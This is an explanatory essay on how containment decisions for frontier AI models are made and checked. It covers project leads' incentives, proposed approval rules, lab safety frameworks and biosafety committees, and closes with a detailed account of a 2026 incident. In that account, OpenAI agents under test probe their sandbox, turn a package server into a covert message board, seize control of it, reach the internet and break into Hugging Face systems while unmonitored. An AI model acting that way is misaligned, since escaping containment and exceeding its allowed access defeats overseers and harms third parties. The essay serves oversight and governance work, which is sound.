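# Holding the leaders of powerful AI projects to account for containment decisions

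## What a project lead decides and why others should check it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Each company trains and tests a new model, and often uses it internally, before any customer sees it. During that time, a few senior people decide, mostly in private, whether the model can reach the internet, where it can run code, how closely people monitor it, and whether work continues after it does something odd. Their judgement drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

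The project lead is the person whose judgement in practice settles how an AI project runs. That may be the chief executive, the chief scientist or a head of research, so job titles are an uncertain guide. OpenAI's written procedure is a better guide. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews a model's safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that advice then goes to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions", so the lead for a given model is whoever in the leadership makes the final decision on it.

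Containment means the measures that limit what an AI system can reach and do while a company trains, tests or uses it. A typical measure is a sandbox, a computing environment where a model can run code without access to anything outside it. A containment decision is a choice to set, loosen, restore or keep such a measure, which includes continuing unchanged after a warning sign. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Each of these steps was a containment decision, although none concerned a product launch.

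Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to IT之家's summary of the document in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure at that stage.

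A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, safeguards are also required during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

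### Containment decisions in one training run

Imagine a company that starts training a model in January, will hold its release review in June and plans to sell the model in July. In the first week the lead approves the training environment, a set of sandboxes with no access to the live internet. In February the researchers complain that many practice tasks fail because the model cannot download the software packages they require, so the lead allows a connection to one outside package library. In March an automated monitor flags a run in which the model used that connection to probe a server unrelated to its task. The engineers on call stop the run, read the logs for a day and conclude, without being sure, that the model was retrying a failed download. The lead lets the run resume. In April a half-trained version programs better than most of the staff, and the lead gives it to two hundred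 engineers, with access to the company's code. In May tests put its hacking ability close to the framework's top threshold. The testers ask for three more weeks, and the lead lets training continue while they work.

By then the lead has made five containment decisions, and may have been right every time. The June review can still keep the model from customers, but it cannot undo a break-in in March, and the code the model wrote in April is now part of the company's systems, perhaps including those that monitor the model. The reviewers also depend on evidence that the earlier decisions shaped. If the March run resumed before anyone preserved its logs, nobody in June can establish what the model was doing. There may also never be a release to review. Stix and colleagues think companies will probably use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as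 those systems are in service.

Regulators get involved earlier in other industries than in AI. Drug companies, for example, must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where governments and the public generally cannot see what happens inside the developer. Public complaints often lead a company to fix a product after release, but people outside the company cannot complain about problems they never see in a system used only internally.

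OpenAI has itself moved towards earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under that rule, the lead of the imagined run would have had to provide a written argument in March and again in May. The company described its proposals as early guidelines and had not yet turned them into a binding framework.

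### Why a capable and sincere lead can misjudge

The events in that story could happen under a lead who isn't reckless, because running a project itself distorts a person's judgement.

Most of the board's information about the March alert comes from the lead. Helen Toner left OpenAI's board after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and he returned. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Her account is one side of a dispute. Still, a lead who decides what others hear is also worse off, because people who might have caught a mistake don't get the information they need to catch it.

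A project lead also has an incentive to move fast. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A cautious lead accepts such costs and delays now, in full view, but gets no credit for an accident that doesn't happen. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes a much stronger claim in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, where he says he believes that Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks and would rather have the money. That is a guess about motive, and the case for checks doesn't depend on it, because a lead can gain from speed without owning any shares.

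A better motive may put more pressure on a lead to resume a run. In a podcast interview covered in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman was asked about former colleagues who had started rival companies. He said that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake. A lead who thinks this way will see a month's delay as giving a worse-run project a month's advantage, and the more sincerely the lead believes this, the easier it becomes to resume the March run.

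Reputation also affects the decision. The person who approved the package connection in February is now judging whether it was a mistake, perhaps after promising investors a model by July. The lead also knows less about the one point that matters than the junior engineer who read the logs, because bad news gets lost on its way up. Suppose the engineer still has a doubt, that it must pass through four people to reach the lead, and that each passes it on four times in five. The lead will hear of it about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are invented, but they show how much can get lost even when everyone is fairly conscientious.

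### Error, selective reporting and deception

When a lead's account is wrong, the remedy depends on why. Suppose the lead reads the March logs and mistakenly accepts the failed-download explanation. This is an honest error, and a second competent reader with the same logs and time to run another test may well correct it.

A lead can also mislead the board through selective reporting. For example, the lead might truthfully say that monitors cover every training run without mentioning that nobody monitors the separate test runs. Such gaps in monitoring do occur. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. Expertise alone will not protect a board from this kind of omission, because everything it has heard is true, so it also needs records chosen by someone other than the lead.

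A lead who is deceiving the board knows that the model attacked the server but reports a failed download. The lead will answer further questions falsely too, so the board needs preserved records, witnesses who can speak safely, an investigator who does not report to the lead and, ultimately, the power to remove the lead.

These three failures are hard to tell apart from outside. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports Toner's allegations that Altman did not tell the board about the ChatGPT launch or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The first two appear to be omissions. The inaccurate information could be any of the three failures, depending on what Altman knew when he gave it. Toner called his conduct lying. Altman described himself as "an honest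 and trustworthy businessperson" when he testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Musk, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The distinction matters because staff will learn to hide errors if a board treats every error as a lie, and a board that mistakes a lie for an error will rely on the liar to correct it.

### The case for the lead's discretion, and Toner's reply

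There is a serious case for leaving these decisions with the lead, starting with expertise. Outsiders who had a veto but did not understand the work could order something useless or ruinous. In September 2026 an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), explained that training draws on many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and alter the environments. Almost every post the engineer wrote drew five to ten replies telling OpenAI simply to disconnect its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gained would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

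In October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments. This complicates the argument, because OpenAI moved roughly in the direction of the crude demand from outside. The engineer was still right that simply disconnecting the models was not a workable plan, since the company had to build a large indexed archive to train them offline. Adler also had a more drastic step in mind, which was to isolate whole data centres.

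Stopping an AI system can be too urgent to wait for a committee to meet. When OpenAI's monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff on the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. According to IT之家, its "Control Room" system can halt further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. This need for speed is a reason to let people close to the system stop it, but not to let one person decide alone to restart it.

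A single decision-maker is also easier to hold to account than a group, because everyone knows whom to question afterwards, and the lead knows this while deciding. Nine committee members can approve the March restart, each assuming that another has read the logs, and none of them feel responsible for the outcome.

Committees may also make worse decisions. In a comment on *AI 132 Part 2*, the LessWrong reader StanislavKrym pointed out that if each member is more likely than not to vote against slowing down, adding members makes a slowdown less likely. Suppose the model is dangerous, the evidence is unclear, and each member independently has a 40 per cent chance of voting to stop. One person deciding alone would stop the run 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three 35 per cent, and a majority of five 32 per cent. StanislavKrym suggested giving every member a veto. Five people with vetoes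 would stop the dangerous run 92 per cent of the time, but they would also stop a safe one 23 per cent of the time if each had a one-in-twenty chance of objecting wrongly. Real members influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the voting rule matters as much as the number of members.

Toner, who now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued against this on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), the interviewer asked whether Altman was trustworthy. She replied that her position was clear, and added that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, the situation is bad. She wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives taking part.

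The argument holds even if she is wrong about Altman, because an honest lead still hears about the logs second-hand and still wants to ship in July. This is also why disputes over character settle so little. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that such disputes benefit chief executives because they displace discussion of regulating the companies. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, asks the world to judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

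Altman shares some of the worry. He told his interviewer that he dislikes excessive concentrations of power and wants several AI companies competing. Competition may restrain a company in the market, but a rival cannot inspect its sandboxes, and a close race gives the company more to lose by delaying. The evidence better supports an arrangement in which the lead proposes, anyone close to the system can stop it in an emergency, and loosening containment or resuming after a warning requires a second judgement. Toner's call for more people leaves open who should make that judgement. The choice depends on what each candidate can see without the lead's help and what each has the power to enforce.

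### Who can check a lead

Internal reviewers such as the Safety Advisory Group are close to the evidence, but at OpenAI they can only advise. Stix and colleagues propose adding a dedicated board to supervise internal deployment. Directors have more power than internal reviewers. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt OpenAI's releases. The power to halt a release comes late for the decisions of March and April, though.

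In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four external evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but noted that each evaluator works within an agreed scope and without access to Slack. The agreement with Apollo Research, one of the four, lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

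Staff have the least formal power, even though they see the most. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that their objections and resignations are still effective, partly because companies fear losing talent.

Governments can compel companies to act, but usually after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Wiblin also criticises a draft federal bill that he attributes to Anthropic. The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to prove to a federal court that a risk is imminent before halting a training run, and the order would lapse after 45 days.

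| Who | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Test results and safeguards, as far as the project shares them | Usually nothing; at OpenAI they recommend and the leadership decides |
| Board | Mainly what management reports, unless it has its own sources | A halt to a release; the removal of a chief executive |
| External evaluators | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope | Nothing directly; they can publish findings, subject to redaction |
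| Staff | Logs, incidents and daily practice in their own area | Nothing formally, beyond any power to pause a run; they can object, resign or speak out |
| Government | Published plans and reported incidents where the law requires them; more through a lawsuit | Disclosure, penalties or a halt, where a statute or a court allows it |

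## Which containment decisions a lead should not take alone

In the imagined training run, the lead let the model resume work in March, and no rule gave anyone else a say. A decision right is a written rule that specifies who may propose, approve, veto or reverse a given decision. A company has to write these rules before it needs them, because a lead who is already arguing for a restart will see any new rule as an attempt to block it.

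### Writing the rule

A rule needs a trigger, the event that brings it into force. "A significant anomaly" is a poor trigger, because the person who wants to carry on will also be judging what is significant. "Any attempted connection to an address outside the approved list" is much better, because anyone can check the log. The rule then names a proposer, who makes the request in writing, and an approver, who must agree before the work can go ahead. It may also give somebody a veto, which blocks the request unless a higher body overturns it.

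What happens if nobody decides matters as much as who is named to decide. If the March run stays stopped until a reviewer agrees to restart it, the lead has a strong reason to gather evidence quickly. But if it restarts on Friday unless the reviewer objects, the reviewer has to hurry instead, usually with less information than the lead has. When a decision would loosen containment, the safer default is to leave containment as it is.

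This default lets a reviewer block a project by not answering. OpenAI dealt with that risk in its Preparedness Framework by allowing leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". That solution is drastic because it lets leadership skip the check altogether. A deadline would do less damage. For example, if the reviewer has not answered within two working days, the request would go to the board's safety committee, and the containment would stay as it is in the meantime.

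Anyone close to the system should be able to stop it without approval, so only loosening containment needs an emergency exception. Engineers might, for example, want an unreleased model's help with a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Two named people should have to grant the exception together, for one system and one purpose, and it should end automatically at a fixed time. The simplest way to ensure this is to issue access credentials that expire at that time.

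No reviewer could approve everything at a company where thousands of researchers build and alter training environments. The company can instead approve a standard sandbox once, let researchers use it freely, and require a decision only when someone wants to depart from it.

The table suggests how a company might divide six decisions. "Reviewer" means an internal reviewer who does not run the project, and "committee" means the board's safety committee.

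| Decision | Proposes | Approves | May veto | If nobody decides | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Lead | Reviewer | Committee | The run does not start | None |
| Test with safeguards off or with internet access | Head of the test team | Reviewer | Head of security | The team tests offline with safeguards on | Reviewer and head of security together; ends after 24 hours |
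| Widen internal deployment | Lead | Reviewer | Head of security | Access stays with current users | Reviewer and head of security together, for named people; ends after 72 hours |
| Continue after an anomaly | Lead | A reviewer who did not approve the original set-up | Head of security | The run stays stopped | None; investigators may read the records |
| End a pause | Lead | Reviewer for one run; committee for a company-wide pause | Head of security | The pause continues | Reviewer and head of security together, for repair work; ends after 24 hours |
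| Release a model | Lead | Reviewer and committee | Head of security | No release | None |

None of this works if the lead can dismiss a reviewer for refusing. If the lead is also the chief executive, the committee should have to approve the reviewer's appointment and removal. The same protection should cover the head of security. The lead should be able to appeal to the committee in writing against any refusal, since reviewers can be timid or wrong.

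Reviewing restarts after anomalies would probably take up most of the reviewers' time. In a hypothetical case where monitors stopped 20 runs a day and each took a reviewer an hour, the company would need about three full-time reviewers for restarts alone. A company that already spends heavily on computing power for its monitors can afford a few more salaries, but finding people who understand the logs and don't work on the project would be harder.

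### Who has the final word now

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive or designee also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so an adviser who objects too often risks not being reappointed.

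The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) emphasised a narrower power, the authority to delay a launch. The board can reverse or redirect a decision only after leadership has made it.

The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal use. For a model rated High in self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), the corresponding table lists only security controls, even though researchers would be especially keen to use such a model.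 Elsewhere the framework suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that can also carry out long tasks alone, but only as a possible response in an area still under research.

OpenAI has since tightened its practice, writing in November 2026 that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. This requirement would have covered the imagined lead's decision in April to give a half-trained model to two hundred engineers. But OpenAI also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's involvement is optional. OpenAI announced these practices in a website post, and the rule giving leadership the final decision still dates from April 2025.

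Anthropic has moved further towards shared approval, at least for one kind of argument. Under version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determinations. Since version 3, the policy has centred on risk reports, in which the company argues in writing, with evidence, for how much risk its models pose. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the newer policy requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors.

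The rule targets the right argument, because "others are doing it anyway" is the one a lead in a race will find most persuasive. Its weakness is that somebody must first decide whether a case rests on that argument. A lead who concludes that the model's total risk is acceptable doesn't need to argue from marginal risk, and so doesn't need the extra approvals. GovAI describes these approvals as commitments for special cases, which implies that management still makes the ordinary decisions.

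Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (2026) lists further powers that the trust gained in April. The trust may request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause in defined circumstances. It states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this leaves the decision to management and gives nobody else a veto.

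GovAI notes that Anthropic's risk reports cover development as well as deployment. Anthropic writes them on a cycle, with extra updates for individual models when needed. They can show whether the company's general approach is sound, but they are too slow and too broad for deciding whether to restart a particular stopped run the same night.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. That version extended the review to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models that reach the levels for speeding up AI research. The framework assigns approval to a corporate governance body and names no individual. This spreads the responsibility, but outsiders can't tell whether the project's lead has a vote.

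### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The new document explains how the company meets legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring from a nonprofit-controlled company, calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

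The complaint matters because OpenAI's promises may not all be equally enforceable. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under the Californian law if it breaks the newer framework. It may not face those penalties for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The group identifies four such promises, and a comparison of the texts supports its claim more strongly for some than for others.

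The group's summary is right about stopping development. Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Critical hacking ability in almost the same words, calling it Tier 3, but doesn't require a halt. In that framework, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. This is the most serious of the four differences for containment, because the halt applies during training. The summary does omit that the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the required safeguards and controls.

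The group is also right about internal deployment. The newer framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Much of the purpose of a containment rule is to deal with such cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which ones the framework covers.

The evidence on the Safety Advisory Group is more mixed. The Preparedness Framework tasks the group with approving threat models and assessing capabilities and safeguards. In the newer text, the group's recommendations only inform a written justification. But the newer text also refers readers to the older framework's appendix on decision-making, which contains many of the group's duties. A court might have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix binding.

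The complaint is weakest on outside testing. Not For Private Gain contrasts OpenAI's older commitment to work with third parties and its newer statement that it "may solicit and obtain input". But the two differ little, because the older commitment applies only if OpenAI itself decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

The newer document is broader in some respects. It defines a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, and it requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model would stop holding, which any good decision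 record should include.

Before the criticism appeared, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. This statement counters any suggestion that the company has abandoned the older framework. It also confirms the group's main point that some of OpenAI's strictest promises are outside the document it wrote to satisfy regulators.

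### What biosafety committees do differently

Biologists have used a stricter division of decisions for decades. Institutions that receive funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must follow the NIH's guidelines for that research. The principal investigator, the scientist running the project, makes an initial assessment of the containment it needs. An institutional biosafety committee then makes its own assessment. The committee has at least five members, and at least two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. An investigator who sits on the committee may answer questions about their own project but takes no part in approving it.

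The guidelines also sort experiments by when the committee must review them. Investigators can't begin riskier work until the committee has approved it. For some lower-risk work, they may start at the same time as they notify the committee. Investigators must also get approval to change any work that needed prior approval.

An AI company could adopt most of this. It could bar the lead from voting on their own proposal, seat outsiders on the reviewing body, and specify which training environments need prior approval and which need only notice. It could also treat a new package connection as a change to approved work, which would have sent the imagined lead back to the reviewers in February. OpenAI does nearly the opposite, because its leadership picks its advisers and can proceed without them.

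Other features depend on facts about biology. Laboratories share four standard biosafety levels and lists that classify known organisms by risk, which a committee can use as a starting point when it reviews work on a familiar virus. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. A model also changes during training, and the version that two hundred engineers received in April could do things that the March version couldn't. An approval for an AI system should therefore lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if tests show that the model has crossed a stated capability level.

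Biosafety committees are also too slow for some AI decisions. A committee that meets once a month can review a plan for a training run, but it can't decide in the middle of the night whether to restart one. Urgent decisions like that call for a small panel that always has somebody on duty, with the full committee checking the panel's decisions later. An outside member would also see secret plans that competitors would pay a great deal for. Confidentiality agreements can solve part of that problem, provided they don't stop the member from reporting a danger.

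The penalty is the hardest part of university biosafety review to copy. A university that ignores its biosafety committee risks losing federal research money, which it can't easily replace. An AI company faces no automatic penalty for ignoring its own reviewers, so its board or the law has to impose one.

### A test with network access

At the imagined company in May, tests suggest that the model is close to the framework's top threshold for hacking. The testers want to give the model a network connection and to switch off its trained refusals so that they can measure what it can do. Their completed decision record might look like this.

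| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Test the current version for 72 hours with refusals off and a network connection |
| Reason for the connection | 11 of the 60 tasks need software that the company's offline copy lacks |
| What the model can reach | One package library, through a filter that blocks uploads, and 12 target machines that the company owns |
| Trigger for review | Any network connection beyond the standard sandbox |
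| Proposer | The head of the test team |
| Approver | An internal reviewer who did not design the test |
| Veto | The head of security |
| Evidence the approver needs first | The model fails to escape from a deliberately weakened copy of the sandbox, and the monitor catches staff who imitate an escape |
| Automatic stop | Any attempt to connect to another address |
| Restart after a stop | A second reviewer reads the logs and agrees in writing |
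| If nobody decides | The team runs the 49 offline tasks with refusals on |
| Expiry | The network credentials stop working after 72 hours, or earlier if the team changes the model |
| Emergency exception | The approver and the head of security may together add 12 hours, once |
| Records | Logs go to storage that project staff cannot alter |
| Appeal | The lead may ask the safety committee to reverse a refusal |

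Several of these entries draw on safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists as examples. These include logging a model's actions in a database that nobody can edit, having staff pose as a misbehaving model to test the monitors, and running "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can bypass simpler versions of the company's security controls. If a model bypasses the simpler version, the reviewer has a reason to refuse before any real system is at risk.

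A good reviewer would first ask whether the connection is necessary. Engineers might be able to add the missing software to the offline copy in two days, and all 60 tasks could then run without a network. This would delay the lead by two days, but the company would avoid connecting a capable hacking system to anything outside.

Suppose instead that the reviewer approves the test. On the second night the model tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, and the system cuts the connection. The lead thinks it was a failed download, as in March, but this time can't act on that view alone. A second reviewer has the engineers repeat the download in a separate environment to see whether it produces the same request. If it does, the test resumes. If the cause is still unclear, the test stays stopped, the credentials expire on schedule, and the team reports results for the tasks it finished.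 The record also shows what the lead asked for and what the logs contained when the reviewer answered, which makes the lead's later account easy to check.

### How the rules fail

Rules like these usually fail while everyone believes they are following them, and vague triggers are one cause. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale" internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability, but a lead could sincerely believe that deployment to 200 engineers isn't large-scale. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can settle doubts about whether the framework covers a model, but only if someone asks. A numerical trigger would be cruder but safer. The rule might apply to any deployment to more than 50 people or to anyone who can change the code that monitors the model.

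The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points to a similar gap. It objects that the framework's sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Even a rule that names the right approver can achieve little if it lets that person approve on any evidence, however weak.

The halt at the Critical threshold shows what this can lead to. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Not For Private Gain points out that the company gave Astra that rating without updating the framework, and had already restarted its largest training run by then. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI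 could reply that it set out the safeguards for Critical models when it announced Astra's rating, and that this satisfied the condition for continuing. Perhaps it did, but under the framework, leadership makes the final decision on whether the company's new standards are good enough to lift its own halt. The condition would be a stronger check if someone else had to confirm that the company had met it.

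Approval by silence is easier to miss. Imagine a reviewer who receives 30 requests a week and has time to read 20. If silence counts as consent, ten requests are approved unread every week, which adds up to a hundred after ten weeks. Optional review can have much the same effect. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not say there who approves it. Each approval should name the person who gave it and state in a sentence what that person read.

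Exceptions become routine when ending them takes more effort than keeping them. A company that grants five a month, each lasting 30 days, has about five open at any time. If exceptions never expire, it has 60 open after a year, and they have become the real policy. Staff can get around expiry dates by renewing exceptions, so a second renewal should require the full approval process. The safety committee should also see how many exceptions are open and how old each one is.

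OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer. These limits are sensible, but the exception has no end date and does not require anyone to review a safeguard after OpenAI has lowered it.

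A lead who can't get an approval may also try to change the rule. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership ordinarily decides. Yet in 2024 OpenAI said that the board's safety committee would approve the company's integrated safety framework. Amending a rule isn't wrong in itself. Anthropic amended its policy four times between February and July 2026, and one of those changes gave the trust its new powers over outside review. A company can keep that flexibility and still require the safety committee to approve any amendment that loosens a rule. It should also bar the new version from applying to pending requests.

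## How containment decisions were made in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's decision to resume a set of hacking tests on 7 July 2026 closely resembles the imagined lead's restart in March. Staff had just found that AI agents being tested had taken control of an internal server, and they repaired the server before the tests resumed. Within a week, agents from those tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

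Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). This second account mostly reconstructs what the agents did, so most of the evidence about what people decided comes from OpenAI, which made the decisions.

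### The warnings of May and June

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't finish. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which needed online files that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the server that supplied its software packages. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note on that server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet.

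Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, this was the first time anyone at the company had the relevant facts. In its technical report, OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, or whether the team could have stopped the run. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload also used other people's login tokens to make changes on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July attack, but it happened at the same company more than six weeks earlier.

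The training continued. The model that drove most of the July attack, an experimental one that OpenAI never intended to release, was partly trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI reviewed the training records after the attack, it found that agents had earned rewards for probing their surroundings, and that they did so more often as training went on. Stopping in May might have kept the model from learning to probe, which would have had benefits beyond that single run.

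A second warning came a month later from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the test and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run "was not required".

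These staff were close to the evidence, and an order to stop on their advice would have been easy to defend. OpenAI has not explained their reasons or said who received the advice, so it's unclear whether someone more senior agreed with it or nobody made a decision. The staff may also have thought the incident was less serious than it was. OpenAI first mentions responders finding the takeover of the server in its account of 5 July, more than a week after the takeover happened. But even without the takeover, the incident was serious, because agents that OpenAI had put in separate environments were working together through a server they were supposed to use only for downloads.

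### The restart of 7 July

The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and by 6 July they had a rebuilt server running with the known flaws blocked. OpenAI also reported the vulnerability to the company that makes the server software. As a response to a break-in, this was quick and competent.

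But the people in charge didn't know what the break-in was part of. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, on 27 June, but those leaders hadn't learned of it. This could have happened without anyone concealing it, because the first group of responders may have thought they were dealing with an odd test run, and the second with a broken server.

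The repair also removed a clue, because the rebuilt server started empty, without the messages. The old storage still existed, but only someone who already suspected a problem would have had a reason to search it.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, after which researchers launched several experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's technical report does not name the approver or describe the evidence that person had. The project lead, a security manager or the researchers themselves might have made the decision. The first agents that the outside investigators could trace started at about 21:00 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the open internet at 00:06, about three hours later, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

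### The attack and its discovery

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its live service, and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board in this period, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anyone with authority over the test could have ended it during those three days, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

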